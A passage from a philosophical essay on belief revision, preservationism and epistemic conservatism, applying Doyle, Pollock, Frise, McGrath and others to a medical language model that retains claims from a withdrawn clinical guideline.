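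Someone also has to choose the ranking. A new trial may be more recent than a guideline while the guideline comes from a higher authority, and neither recency nor authority alone determines which should rank higher. Doyle points out that combining such criteria into one ranking is formally similar to combining people's votes, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing that meets a small set of reasonable conditions. It may be easier to tell a system "F rests on this guideline" than to state how entrenched F is relative to everything else.

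Doyle also thinks that the two theories are closer than their supporters claim. Both try to make the smallest change that will do, and both allow the choice of basic beliefs to vary with the task. He even shows how a reason maintenance system could follow Harman's policy of keeping beliefs by default. When a node α first comes in, the system adds the reason

({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α),

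which keeps α in until someone challenges it.

This shows that the same program can serve either theory, but it removes the advantage that the foundations theory had in the drug example. If the system had added such a reason for F, withdrawing the guideline would no longer remove F. An unexplained withdrawal undercuts the grounds for F without directly challenging F. An engineer would have to decide whether to count it as a challenge anyway, and the two theories disagree about that.

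Doyle's more useful suggestion is to record reasons without requiring a system to drop every belief that lacks one. The system can still use its records to explain its conclusions or to find what a withdrawn source affected. He describes later systems of this kind, which use recorded reasons to revise beliefs only when convenient.

### Pollock's argument that revision needs the arguments

Gärdenfors and Doyle disagree mainly about efficiency. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a theory based only on a person's beliefs and the logical relations between them will give wrong answers, however efficient it is.

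In the AGM theory, someone who learns something logically consistent with their beliefs adds it and gives nothing up. Pollock and Gillies object that consistency rules out only rebutting defeaters. Undercutting defeaters, which undermine only the grounds for a belief, can be consistent with everything the person believes.

In the example of the withdrawn guideline, "The society has withdrawn the guideline" does not contradict "A is the first treatment for C". If the system had no view on whether the guideline was still in force, then under the AGM rule it would add the first claim and keep the second. A defender of AGM could say that the system should also have believed that the guideline was in force. The withdrawal would then contradict one of its beliefs and force a revision. But whether the system should also give up the claim about A would depend on the entrenchment ranking, which would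 have to represent the guideline as the reason for that claim.

Pollock and Gillies also show that two believers can have the same beliefs and yet need to respond differently to the same evidence. They assign each argument a strength between 0 and 1, equal to that of its weakest part. Suppose two systems have the same beliefs, but one's argument for F has a strength of 0.9 and the other's has a strength of 0.6. If both then receive an argument against F with a strength of 0.7, the first should keep F and the second should give it up.

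A record of current beliefs also omits rejected conclusions that still matter. Suppose Smith and Jones seem equally reliable, and each accuses the other of lying. A believer should accept neither accusation. If Smith then reports that it is raining, the believer should not take his word for it either, because the accusation against him remains unresolved. Pollock and Gillies therefore represent a believer's state as an inference graph, which contains every conclusion drawn so far, the grounds for each and the defeaters between them. Pollock implemented the underlying theory in a program called OSCAR.

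These examples make a strong case that reasons matter when beliefs change, but they do not show what to do with a belief whose reasons are lost. Under Pollock and Gillies's rules, a conclusion gets a degree of justification of 0 if it has no recorded basis and did not come directly from perception. Applying these rules to the nurse gives the result Harman found absurd. Pollock and Gillies do not claim that people store inference graphs in their heads, so they could say that she has grounds she cannot state, but they would then have to explain what those grounds are.

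### Which objections apply to a machine

Some of these objections depend on the limits of human memory. A person cannot remember the source of every belief, but a computer can save the source of every database entry and the inputs to every logged inference. Doyle notes that a useful system need not reason as people do, and that people may prefer one that reasons differently if it gets better results. If a machine keeps such records, the theory no longer implies that it should abandon most of what they cover. The argument from clutter is also much weaker, because stored sources do not take up a person's attention.

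Using the records still takes computing time, both for relabelling and for computing assumption sets. If that time grows exponentially, a faster computer only postpones the problem. Gärdenfors's claim that justifications seldom fail is about the world, not about memory. It may be true of facts about ancient history, but medical societies revise their guidelines regularly. A company could reasonably record reasons for treatment advice but not for the names of bones.

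Harman holds that people may keep beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten. The question of whether to keep such beliefs would arise even with unlimited memory, because a believer might receive some beliefs without reasons attached. A language model is in this position with nearly everything in its parameters, since ordinary training leaves no record of sources. The foundations theory, applied strictly, would require the model to give up almost all of these beliefs at once. Logging new inferences would not supply the missing grounds, so developers would need some way to reconstruct them, perhaps through training-data attribution.

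A log can also contain the wrong reasons. Ordinary software can record which database entry a system retrieved, but when a language model writes "based on the society's guideline" beside a note, that text may not describe what produced the claim. A reason maintenance system would accept the stated reason anyway, because it works only with the reasons it receives. After the withdrawal, the system would correctly mark the note as out, but the model could write the same claim again at the next consultation, because its parameters have not changed. To prevent this, the company would have to block any treatment claim that cannot be traced to a source still in force, including correct ones.

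## The view that a kept belief inherits its original justification

Preservationists would let the medical system keep many claims that nobody can trace to a source. In their view, a believer needs good reasons when forming a belief but doesn't have to keep those reasons afterwards. In Frise's (2017) formulation, from *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, if a belief that p is justified when it is formed at t₁, and memory keeps it until t₂, then it is prima facie justified at t₂. A prima facie justified belief is justified overall unless there is a defeater.

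This view gives a simple answer to the problem of forgotten evidence. The nurse was justified in believing what she learned about drug A from a guideline, so she is still justified after forgetting where she learned it. The view answers the problem of stored beliefs in the same way, since her belief stays justified while she sleeps because its justification comes from her past and not from her current experience.

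Preservationists also claim to avoid the problem of forgotten defeat, since their conditional covers only beliefs that were justified to begin with. If the nurse had believed a sales leaflet that she had good reason to distrust, the conditional would not cover her belief even after she forgot the leaflet. This answer is less complete when the defeater arrives after the belief is formed. The woman who forgot her husband's remark about the boxes in her basement was justified when she formed her belief, so the conditional does cover it. Preservationists must therefore add that a defeater can still defeat a belief after the believer forgets it. They would need the same addition for a model that loses the withdrawal notice between conversations.

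Anti-generativism is the claim that memory can never create justification. The conditional does not imply this claim, but philosophers have often called it "preservationism" too. According to Frise, critics attacked anti-generativism under that name, while preservationism itself went unchallenged for over forty years.

### Burge's and Goldman's versions

Tyler Burge's version starts from the claim that any reasoning that takes time relies on memory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*. Suppose a pharmacist works out a dose by multiplying the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram, then dividing the result by the drug's concentration. While she is dividing, she is no longer thinking about what supported that result. Burge thinks that memory preserves the support, so her conclusion can rest on it.

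Thomas Kelly objects to preservationism, but one of his examples also suggests that a belief's justification can depend on its past. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* describes two diners who each want to leave a 20% tip. One has a bill of $15.50, takes 10%, doubles it and correctly gets $3.10. The other has a bill of $13.50 but miscalculates and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the amount of the bill, which leaves them psychologically alike in every relevant way. Kelly thinks that only the diner who reasoned correctly is justified in believing that $3.10 is 20% of the bill. If so, the difference in justification must come from something in the past.

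Alvin Goldman argues that if no justification carried over from the past, there would be a "continual clearing of the justificational slate", and people would be justified in very few of their beliefs at any time. This argument does not establish preservationism, because a different theory on which the past matters could be true. Goldman nevertheless finds preservationism so plausible that he uses it as evidence for reliabilism.

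Reliabilists need memory to be reliable in a particular way. Frise, in *Reliabilism's Memory Loss*, sets out the two ways in which a belief can be justified on Goldman's theory:

1. The belief comes from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs, such as basic perception.
2. The belief comes from a process that does take beliefs as inputs, all of those beliefs were justified, and the process is conditionally reliable.

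A process is conditionally reliable if it tends to give true beliefs when its inputs are true. Good inference meets this standard, though it often leads from false premises to false conclusions. Memory's input is yesterday's belief, and its output is today's. If memory is conditionally reliable and yesterday's belief was justified, today's is justified too. Reliabilists therefore accept preservationism only for believers whose memory works well. Conservatives such as McGrath don't need this condition, because they hold that already having a belief counts in favour of keeping it.

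### Frise's three dilemmas

Frise presents three dilemmas for preservationists. The one most relevant to the withdrawn guideline concerns Brown, who formed a justified belief years ago by reading a textbook called *United States History*. She has forgotten both the evidence and the book, and now discovers that the book is mostly false. Preservationists have to say whether this discovery defeats her justification.

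Suppose Brown's discovery about *United States History*, the book she learned her claim from, removes her justification. Frise imagines a twin who is mentally just like Brown but learned the same claim from a different book, *American History*. The twin makes the same discovery about *United States History* and keeps her justification. Neither woman can see any connection between the discovery and her belief, so Frise finds it implausible that only Brown should lose her justification. People often forget their sources, so they would also lose many justifications this way without noticing.

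If instead the discovery does not defeat Brown's justification, she may keep a belief that she could not justifiably form today on the same evidence. Frise calls this "grandfathering". Her ignorance then also protects her belief, because almost nothing she learns about one source will show that all her forgotten evidence was bad. Even if she found out that her old history teacher had deliberately assigned an unreliable book, she might also have heard the claim elsewhere.

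Preservationists disagree about whether Brown keeps her justification. Frise cites Naylor and Senor as sympathetic to the view that she loses it, and Harman and McGrath as holding that she keeps it.

The loss is easier to accept for a trained model than for Brown. Suppose one medical model learned about drug A only from the guideline and another only from an independent trial, and neither has a record of its source. Once the guideline is withdrawn, someone with access to both training records has good reason to distrust the first model's claim about the drug, but not the second's. It seems reasonable to judge the models differently, as an externalist would. But this judgement can't guide either model, since neither has the information needed to identify which one has lost its support.

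Another dilemma starts with Smith, who has a justified stored belief but has forgotten his evidence for it. A duplicate of Smith who has just come into existence has the same belief and apparent memories, but no past. If the duplicate's belief is unjustified, two mentally identical people differ in justification, even though the duplicate has made no mistake. If it is justified, something other than inheritance must justify it, and that might justify Smith's belief as well. Frise points to one candidate, a disposition to recall the claim as something known, which the duplicate can have without a past. A reliabilist could explain the duplicate's justification separately, but then preservationism would not fully solve the problem of stored beliefs.

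A real case like this would require the same parameters to arise by chance. Copying a model to a new server does not produce one, because the copy's parameters still come from the original training. The dilemma therefore matters mainly for the theory of what justifies stored beliefs and has little bearing on how a company should treat its models.

Frise's remaining dilemma is about failed recall. Suppose three people have kept the same justified belief. When asked about it, one recalls the answer vividly, one recalls it dimly, and one recalls nothing. Frise thinks the dim recollection gives less justification than the vivid one. If failing to recall the answer leaves justification unchanged, the person who recalls nothing is as justified as the person who recalls it vividly, and so more justified than the person who recalls it dimly, which seems absurd.

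A preservationist might reply that vivid recall adds justification. But then a belief that fell just short of knowledge could become knowledge simply because the person recalled it, which Frise also finds implausible. The preservationist might instead say that failed recall lowers justification. Frise thinks the best explanation would be that a stored belief is justified only if the person is disposed to recall it. Preservationists would then be relying on the same disposition that might justify the belief of Smith's duplicate, and the appeal to the past would seem unnecessary.

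A person's failure to recall a belief may last only a moment and show little about whether they have kept it. A language model, however, may fail to answer "drug A" every time a doctor words her question one way, yet give that answer every time she words it another way. It is then unclear whether the model has kept the belief, and preservationism applies only if it has.

### Memory that alters or adds to its contents

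The view fits most naturally with the storehouse picture of memory, which psychologists have largely abandoned. Evidence that memory alters what it stores does not refute the view, which concerns only beliefs that memory keeps unchanged. But if people keep few beliefs unchanged, the view explains little of the justification they seem to have. A common reply is that memory can reconstruct the past and still be mostly right. Kourken Michaelian, a reliabilist, goes further and argues that reconstruction can produce new justified beliefs because it is reliable.

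Jennifer Lackey also argues that memory can create justification. In one kind of case, someone perceives a detail without attending to it and forms a belief about it only later. Suppose a nurse walks past a whiteboard while thinking about something else, and that evening recalls that it showed bed 4 as empty. She had no belief about bed 4 until then, so memory seems to have given her a new justified belief. Sven Bernecker objects that seeing the whiteboard had already given her a reason to believe it, and that memory only helped her form a belief based on that reason.

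In another of Lackey's cases, a person has a justified belief and then acquires a misleading defeater. When the person loses the defeater, the belief becomes justified again. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, does not find Lackey's counterexamples compelling. He replies that memory preserved the original support all along, and that this support became effective again once nothing defeated it. This seems right about where the support came from, but on his account memory still helps make the belief justified overall.

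Frise argues that reliabilists must accept that memory can make an originally unjustified belief justified. Suppose Rico forms a belief for no good reason and retains it in memory. Later, his memory reconstructs the same claim from other information, without using the old belief. If that kind of reconstruction is reliable, reliabilism implies that Rico's belief is now justified despite its bad origin. Goldman had counted it in reliabilism's favor that it makes a belief's justification depend on its history, and Frise thinks this result weakens that argument.

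A medical model could be in Rico's position. It might have learned from a sales leaflet that A is the first treatment for C, and also be able to infer this from what it learned about the drug and the disease. On the reliabilist account, the belief could still be justified despite the leaflet if the other route were reliable. The model may also combine several things it has learned to give advice that no training document contains. Preservationism cannot explain what justifies that advice, since the model had no earlier belief to keep.

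Training can also change the content of a claim. A model's parameters usually cannot hold all the training text word for word, so training compresses it. Some loss of detail may do no harm, and Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann argue that incomplete remembering can even make a belief more likely to be true by simplifying it. If the guideline recommended A on the basis of four trials, a model that loses the number of trials has one less detail to get wrong. But if the guideline made an exception for patients with kidney disease, a model that loses the exception has a stronger claim than the guideline supported. This new claim can't inherit the original claim's justification.

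A model whose parameters stay fixed after training stores its contents more exactly than a person does. The parameters a company loads in two years can be identical to those it saved today. Any distortion comes from training, later changes to the parameters, or the way the model composes an answer.

### Which training process to judge

A model's kept belief can inherit a justification only if the belief was justified originally. The society's experts had trial results to support their guideline, but the model may have read only the guideline. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, defends the view that someone who accepts a speaker's testimony may believe it for the speaker's reasons. If this extends to written guidelines, the model could inherit the support of trials it never read about. But it would have to accept what the guideline says, and a model in pre-training may only be learning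 to predict the text.

A reliabilist can avoid that question by asking whether training tends to produce true beliefs. But the same training can be described as training on web text, on medical text or on clinical guidelines. Web text might contain too many falsehoods for training on it to count as reliable, while training on guidelines might be very reliable. Whether the belief about drug A is justified would then depend on which description is used. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects reliabilism about people too.

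If the training process is described too narrowly, every true belief learned from a sentence counts as justified, because "training on this sentence about drug A" gives only true beliefs if the sentence is true and only false ones if it isn't. A further difficulty, specific to training, is that several documents may together produce a belief that none would have produced alone. Goldman allows a belief to have several causal histories and requires only one to be reliable throughout. That helps if the guideline alone would have produced the belief, but not if the model acquired it only because several sources repeated it.

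Frise notes that reliabilists usually discuss memory without first solving the generality problem, relying on rough judgements about which process matters. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman aims to explain the standards people ordinarily use, so he can appeal to such judgements. No equally settled standards exist for language models. For the hospital's purposes, a sensible description would group claims with similar sources and similar rates of change, because both affect how often the claims will be wrong.

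### Errors from sources, storage and age

An illustrative calculation shows why the grouping matters. Suppose 95% of the claims in a model's sources are true, training stores 90% of claims without distortion, and every distorted claim is false. Suppose also that distortion is equally common among true and false claims. The share of stored claims that are true at the end of training is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

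If 4% of the true claims then become false each year and no false claim becomes true, the share after two years is

0.855 × 0.96² ≈ 0.788, or about 79%.

For 1,000 claims, the losses are as follows.

| Point in time | True claims | Newly lost | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 950 | 50 | False in the sources |
| End of training | 855 | 95 | Distorted in storage |
| One year later | 821 | 34 | Out of date |
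| Two years later | 788 | 33 | Out of date |

Under preservationism, a false claim from a good source may have been justified when the model learned it, and that justification can last. A distorted claim can't inherit the justification of the original, but an outdated claim can, since the model has kept exactly what it learned. The belief about drug A is therefore still prima facie justified after the society withdraws the guideline, even if it is now false. Policies can also outlast the conditions that suited them.

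Reliabilists have to decide whether ageing counts against the reliability of memory. In the example, training turns 90% of true source claims into true stored claims, but that figure falls to about 83% over the next two years, although the parameters do not change. One way to exclude ageing is to date the claims. "The society recommended A in 2024" stays true if the society withdraws the recommendation in 2025, whereas "A is the first treatment for C" may not. But a doctor choosing a treatment today needs the undated claim.

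Michael Huemer thinks that justification weakens with time because there are more chances for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that two people might begin and end in the same mental states, with one taking an hour and the other a year. It is hard to see why the extra time alone should matter. But if the facts can change, a belief is more likely to become false over a year than over an hour. How quickly facts of that kind change is therefore a better guide than time alone to how much justification weakens.

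The 4% average could combine very different rates for different kinds of claim. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims are about anatomy and 1% of the true ones become false each year, while the other 100 are about treatments and 31% of the true ones do. The average in the first year is still 4%. After two years, about 84% of the anatomy claims would be true but only about 41% of the treatment claims, and the overall figure would still be about 79%. So training on guidelines could be more reliable than training on general medical text when training ends and much less reliable two years later.

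These percentages are invented, and published measurements do not supply real values for all of them. For example, Guan and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 gave superseded answers, but they built their questions from guidelines that had changed, so the rate does not estimate how many of the model's stored claims are outdated. The rate also does not measure ageing alone. Ageing would have produced a sharp drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, which they did not find, so some of the outdated answers were probably faults of acquisition.

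## The view that holding a belief counts in favour of keeping it

Preservationists can do little to justify a belief that was unjustified when it was formed. If the medical model learned from a sales leaflet that A is the first treatment for C, there is no earlier justification to preserve. Epistemic conservatives think the model might still be right to keep the belief simply because it already has it, as long as there is no defeater.

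### Three conservative theses

Vahid (2004), in *Varieties of epistemic conservatism*, finds that philosophers use the term "epistemic conservatism" for several claims that are not equivalent. Three of these claims are relevant here, and each has a well-known defender.

Lawrence Sklar holds that someone who believes a hypothesis need not reject it merely because she discovers an incompatible one that is equally good. Suppose a doctor believes that a drug works by reducing inflammation, then learns that the trial results fit equally well with the idea that it works by widening blood vessels. Sklar would let her keep her original explanation.

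Gilbert Harman holds that a person is justified in continuing to accept something, whether or not it has a rival, unless she has a special reason to stop. This is the positive side of his argument from lost reasons. On this view, the nurse can go on believing what she once learned about A.

Roderick Chisholm makes a stronger claim, that anything we find ourselves believing has some presumption in its favour unless our other beliefs explicitly contradict it. On this view, merely holding a belief gives it some justification, though Chisholm thought it was of the lowest degree. Sklar rejected the claim as too strong. Harman sometimes wrote as if he accepted it, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't fit his argument. If merely holding a belief justified it, nobody could lose a justification by forgetting evidence, and Harman's problem would not arise.

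Sklar's thesis is the hardest to defend as a rule for reaching the truth. If two incompatible explanations are equally probable, neither can have a probability above 1/2. With four, the limit is 1/4. A doctor who keeps finding equally good rivals but remains just as confident in her first explanation ignores these limits. The thesis also has an odd implication. Suppose a second doctor starts with the blood-vessel explanation, learns about the inflammation one and switches because she finds it more elegant. Both doctors now hold the same belief on the same trial results, but the thesis implies that only the one who held it first is justified. Philosophers who think the same evidence can permit more than one attitude may not mind this.

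Kevin McCain's formulation is more careful. If a person believes p, and p is not incoherent, she is justified in retaining p for as long as p is undefeated. Her belief is defeated if either of these conditions holds:

1. She has better reasons for believing not-p than for believing p.
2. Her reasons for p and for not-p are equally good, and not-p coheres at least as well as p does with her other beliefs.

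McCain leaves out of her "other beliefs" any that depend directly on p for their justification, because otherwise p could help to protect itself.

If the medical society withdraws its guideline without explanation, the first condition may not apply, because the withdrawal need not be evidence that A is a bad treatment. But if the guideline was the model's only reason to favour A, the model now has no reason either way, and whether its belief about A survives depends on coherence. The model's belief that the pharmacy should stock A doesn't count, since it depends on the claim about A. The belief about A may survive if the model also believes that A blocks the process that causes C, but it is defeated if nothing else the model believes favours A.

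Those verdicts seem sensible, but they come from evidence and coherence, and the fact that the model already held the belief adds very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to McCain's account in general. McCain himself says that a belief is not one of the person's reasons for holding it.

### McGrath's argument from memory

In *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism*, McGrath gives a larger role to holding a belief, arguing that someone who believes p is prima facie rational in retaining that belief. In his main case, a man's six-year-old son tells him that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War. The claim is false, and the man has good reason not to rely on the boy, but he believes it anyway. Years later he has forgotten who told him, but he still knows that there were three Punic Wars and that Rome fought Carthage in them.

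McGrath thinks it is now rational for the man to keep the belief about Hannibal. From the man's perspective, it looks just like the many things he knows about ancient history. If he dropped this belief and kept the others, he could not give any reason for treating it differently. But preservationists must say he should drop it, because he was not rational when he formed it.

A critic might reply that the man is blameless but not rational, like someone who uses a fallacious form of reasoning without having learned that it is fallacious. McGrath answers that keeping the belief is more than excusable, because rationality in revising beliefs depends on what a person currently has to work with. He adds that preservationists would still have to explain why the man is blameless, and that they can't do so by pointing to the belief's origin.

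The man might instead have evidence that he has overlooked, but McGrath doubts that there is enough of it. Most people who are sure that there were three Punic Wars know few other facts that support the number three. They could cite the fact that they remember it, but young children have rational memory beliefs before they have any beliefs about their own memories. A feeling of remembering can't always be the evidence either, since people often reason from stored beliefs without it. McGrath concludes that rationally keeping a belief doesn't generally require evidence for it.

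The argument transfers quite well to a language model. If the model has no way to distinguish what it learned from the leaflet and what it learned from guidelines, dropping only the leaflet claim would be arbitrary from its perspective. But McGrath is asking what it is rational for a believer to do with the information it has. A hospital wants to know how often the model's beliefs are true, and McGrath allows that a belief can be rational to keep even when it is false and came from an unreliable source. His argument could at most excuse the model for keeping the claim, and it gives the hospital no reason to accept the model's advice.

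### A coin that nobody has looked at

In David Christensen's best-known counterexample, a coin lands out of sight and someone decides, without looking, to believe it landed tails. Nobody would call this belief justified, but Chisholm's thesis seems to give it some justification.

Christensen compares it with his own belief that India has more people than the United States. He can't remember how he learned this, so he can't cite his original grounds for it any more than for the other belief. He thinks only the belief about India is reasonable, and he explains why much as Feldman explained his own belief about Mario Cuomo. Christensen generally learned such facts from reliable sources, and his family would probably have corrected a mistake. If background beliefs can explain the difference, a conservative principle is unnecessary.

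Vahid replies that the coin case doesn't involve forgotten evidence, because there was never any evidence to forget. He doubts that the belief about India does either, since Christensen has forgotten only which source he relied on and still believes it was reliable. This reply helps Harman, whose thesis was meant for people who have lost their evidence, but not Chisholm, whose presumption covers every belief.

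Ted Poston, another conservative, suggests that holding a belief contributes to its justification only when the person has no evidence for or against it. But a person in that position could then properly say "The coin landed tails, but I have no evidence that it did", which sounds absurd. McGrath's account offers a better answer. The person remembers not looking at the coin, so they can see with very little thought that the belief has no basis. The man with the belief about Hannibal can't do the same, because he no longer remembers his conversation with his son.

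### The conversion and boost objections

According to the conversion objection, conservatism lets people turn an unjustified belief into a justified one just by adopting it. Suppose a gambler sees a fair roulette wheel land on red five times and concludes that black is now more likely. He had no good reason to draw this conclusion, but conservatism implies that once he believes it, he is prima facie rational to keep believing it.

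McGrath responds by widening the range of defeaters. The gambler remembers his reasoning and could see what is wrong with it using ordinary human abilities. McGrath therefore counts a defeater against a belief if the believer could construct that defeater from what they already have in mind, even if they haven't done so.

McGrath has to limit this rule, because otherwise almost nobody would count as rational. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that Bertrand Russell later showed to be inconsistent. Frege already had the beliefs from which the contradiction follows, but deriving it took brilliance, so McGrath doesn't consider him irrational for missing it.

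There is no obvious limit on how much computation to expect from a language model. A model may overlook a conflict when it answers immediately but find it after thousands of words of reasoning. McGrath refers to properly functioning human abilities, but a developer would have to set the limit for a model. With a generous limit, many more of the model's stored beliefs would have constructible defeaters.

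According to the boost objection, if holding a belief adds justification, someone who already has good evidence for a claim could strengthen her case simply by starting to believe it. McCain, following Feldman, denies that all additional support makes a belief better justified, since some support is redundant. McGrath gives the example of someone who knows that Lincoln is the capital of Nebraska and then hears it from another person. The remark doesn't make her belief better justified, although it would have helped someone who didn't know.

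McGrath also offers a different response in case this one fails. In his example, if a friend simply says that few birds will visit a feeder in summer, the friend's word gives the listener a reason to believe it. But if the friend first explains that birds have plenty of worms and insects to eat in summer, the fact that he believes the conclusion adds no further reason, unless he is unusually good at judging such evidence. McGrath suggests that something similar is true of people's own beliefs. On this version of conservatism, holding a belief counts in favour of keeping it only when the believer lacks special information about their past evidence, which mostly limits the view to long-held beliefs.

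McGrath discusses a strange consequence of this restriction. A woman remembers seeing her brother-in-law several times with a stranger and concludes that he is having an affair. While she has those memories, holding the belief adds nothing to the case for keeping it. If she takes a pill that erases the memories but leaves the belief, holding it begins to count. McGrath replies that she need not be more rational than before, and that she may lose other things of value, such as knowledge. A medical system that deleted the sources from its notes to save space would be in a similar position. Each note might be as rational to keep as before, but nobody could use the notes to find out which claims came from the withdrawn guideline.

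### Rival belief systems and dogmatism

Conservatives often argue that a person can improve her beliefs only by relying on some she already has, so those must have some justification from the start. If she gave up every uncertain belief, she would have almost none left, and would lose even her beliefs about which methods are reliable.

Roger White and Abelard Podgorski object that this argument would justify too many systems of belief. Two people might have very different beliefs and habits of thought that are equally coherent. If both systems are justified, it is unclear why either person should prefer their own. Suppose one medical model learned from one country's guidelines that A is the first treatment for disease C, and another learned from a different country's guidelines that B is. Each model's beliefs about the disease are coherent. A conservative could allow both models to keep their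 beliefs, but that doesn't help a hospital choose between them.

Christensen makes a related objection with an imaginary machine. At a party, a man who likes reading about fish meets a professional fish biologist. The man has a device that can find a claim about fish on which they disagree and replace his belief with hers. Christensen thinks the man should use it. In Christensen's view, conservatives go wrong by giving a person's beliefs special weight because they belong to that person.

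McGrath replies that using the machine is an action, like asking the biologist a question. A person can sensibly ask her about fish, knowing that her answers will probably change some of their beliefs, and still keep those beliefs until she answers. McGrath also denies that conservatism has to be partial. A belief may deserve trust because beliefs in general are presumably well formed, rather than because it is one's own.

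This answers the charge of partiality, but it weakens conservatism in disagreements. If every belief deserves some trust, so does the second model's belief in B. Once the first model learns about the second, and has no reason to think itself more reliable, the two presumptions cancel out, and the first model's holding A gives A no advantage over B.

White also objects that the conservative's reasoning leads to dogmatism. If I believe p and want to believe only truths, then by my present standards any change of mind about p would be a mistake. So I should avoid anything that might change my mind, an attitude White assumes nobody would endorse. McGrath's distinction between beliefs and actions answers part of the objection. Permission to keep a belief until there is a reason to drop it is not a reason to avoid looking for reasons to drop it. For example, a company could let its model keep the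 belief about A and still check the society's website every week.

Podgorski makes this distinction central to his theory, which he calls dynamic conservatism. He rejects the idea that holding a belief justifies it. His rules are about when a person must reconsider a question. People may keep a belief until they have some special reason to reopen the question, such as the answer becoming important or better evidence becoming available. The effort involved counts against reopening it.

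This explains why the nurse may keep her belief about A while she is working on something else. It is less helpful when a patient with C arrives, because the answer now matters and she has still forgotten her evidence. Podgorski admits that his theory does not support actively reaffirming the belief then, unless she has other relevant evidence, such as how reliable her memory is. This limits the theory's use for a medical model, since people usually ask about A when they need an answer.

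*Evaluating epistemic virtues* reports a broader defence of conservatism by William Lycan, who argues that every objection to it also counts against the other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity. Even if he is right, this could be a reason to doubt that simplicity is a guide to truth, rather than a reason to accept conservatism.

### Whether anyone can have a bare belief

Testing Chisholm's thesis directly requires a belief that has nothing in its favour except that someone holds it. Coren (2018), in *Epistemic conservatism and bare beliefs*, defines a bare belief as one stripped of all personal memory and epistemic context. He considers it practically inconceivable that people like us could have one, though he does not think the idea is contradictory.

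Christensen's belief about India, for example, comes with assumptions about his family and how he usually learns geography. Coren considers someone who, after hypnosis or a blow to the head, believes that the number of stars is prime. He can imagine guessing or wishing that the number is prime, but not believing it without any reasons. He concludes that we can't evaluate conservatism on its own terms.

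The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that brain injuries can produce beliefs directly, without any reasoning. It also distinguishes a belief's connection to other beliefs from its justification by them. A belief about stars must be connected to other beliefs, because someone with no idea what a star is could not have it. But conservatives need only say that a belief can have some justification that does not come from the others.

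Holtrop (2025), in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief*, avoids the problem differently. He argues that conservatism does not require bare beliefs to exist, and that we can evaluate it by how well it fits our firm intuitions about holding beliefs in general. He traces a belief's positive status to a person's cognitive faculties as a whole. That makes the view easier to evaluate, but the status then depends on more than holding the belief. If those faculties were thoroughly unreliable, it would be hard to see why the beliefs they produce should have any presumption in their favour.

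### Whether model editing supplies the missing case

Model editing might seem to provide the bare belief that Coren can't imagine. Suppose an engineer picks drug Z at random and changes the model's parameters so that it names Z as the first treatment for C. No document or inference led the model to this answer, so the change is more like the blow to the head than like learning from a leaflet.

Whether the result is a bare belief depends on how far the edit reaches. If the model answers "drug Z" to one question but still recommends A when a doctor describes a patient, it probably has a new response rather than a new belief. On Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the state would lack coherence, and the model might not use it for anything else. If the edit reaches much further, the model may also represent trials of Z and how Z might work. It would then have a belief, but not a bare one, because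 other states would support it.

An intermediate case seems possible. An engineer could insert a claim on which the model has no other evidence, such as that the society's founder was born on a Tuesday. The model could understand this claim and use it to answer related questions, such as whether the founder was born at a weekend. The claim would then be connected to the model's other beliefs but not supported by them, which is the kind of isolation a conservative needs. This would still be a belief-like state in a machine, so it would not disprove Coren's claim about people.

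Finding such a state also wouldn't settle whether holding it justifies it. Someone who knows about the edit will think the claim has nothing in its favour, since the engineer could just as easily have chosen Wednesday. But from the model's perspective, the claim may look like any other fact whose source it can't identify, so McGrath's reasoning about Hannibal would allow the model to keep it. Researchers can use experiments with implanted beliefs to measure how widely an edit affects a model's answers, but not to determine which standpoint is right.

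The case does show that a presumption in favour of beliefs depends on how they were formed. McGrath defends the presumption by assuming that beliefs are usually well formed, and Holtrop refers to a believer's cognitive faculties. The inserted claim didn't come from anything like a faculty for finding the truth. If an engineer made thousands of random edits to a model, anyone who knew about them would have good reason to abandon the presumption for that model's beliefs.

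### When a model's belief is evidence

It is easy to confuse conservatism with a more ordinary idea, which is that a reliable believer's beliefs are evidence. Suppose an auditor is checking medical claims with a certain type of model. Past tests show that such models hold a claim of this kind with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false. The auditor has a credence of 0.5 in a new claim, then learns that the model holds it. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence should be

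(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

If the model does not hold the claim, the auditor's credence should fall to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

The auditor doesn't need conservatism for either step. The model's belief is useful for the same reason as a positive result from a good laboratory test, and its value depends on the two error rates. Suppose that, when a claim comes from guidelines that have since changed, the model has a 0.8 probability of believing it whether or not it is still true. The auditor's credence then stays at 0.5. A conservative who holds that every belief has some justification would still presume in favour of the outdated belief, unless the high error rate counts as a defeater.

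The model can't use this calculation in the same way. Suppose training has already brought its credence in the claim to 0.89, or odds of 8 to 1. If the model noticed that it held the belief and multiplied by 8 again, its odds would rise to 64 to 1 and its credence to about 0.98. It would have counted the same training evidence twice. McGrath's bird-feeder example illustrates the same mistake, since someone who has already heard and assessed all of a friend's evidence usually learns nothing more from the friend's conclusion.

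The auditor can make this mistake too. If she has already raised her credence in the claim after reading the guideline, and the model learned the claim only from that guideline, the model's agreement gives her little or no further support. The same is true of a second model trained on the same text. She could multiply her odds by 8 for each model only if the models' errors were independent, given whether the claim is true.

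A person who has forgotten her original evidence is better placed to treat her own belief as evidence, as in the reply that Schwarz reports. The nurse could ask how likely she would be to hold this belief if it were false, without counting her original evidence twice. This would be harder for a language model, because it has no credence that excludes the effect of training.

### Minimal change in the AGM theory

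The AGM theory, which Gärdenfors preferred to keeping records of reasons, gives conservatism a mathematical form. It represents a believer by a belief set K, which contains every sentence they accept together with all the logical consequences of those sentences. There are three ways to change the set:

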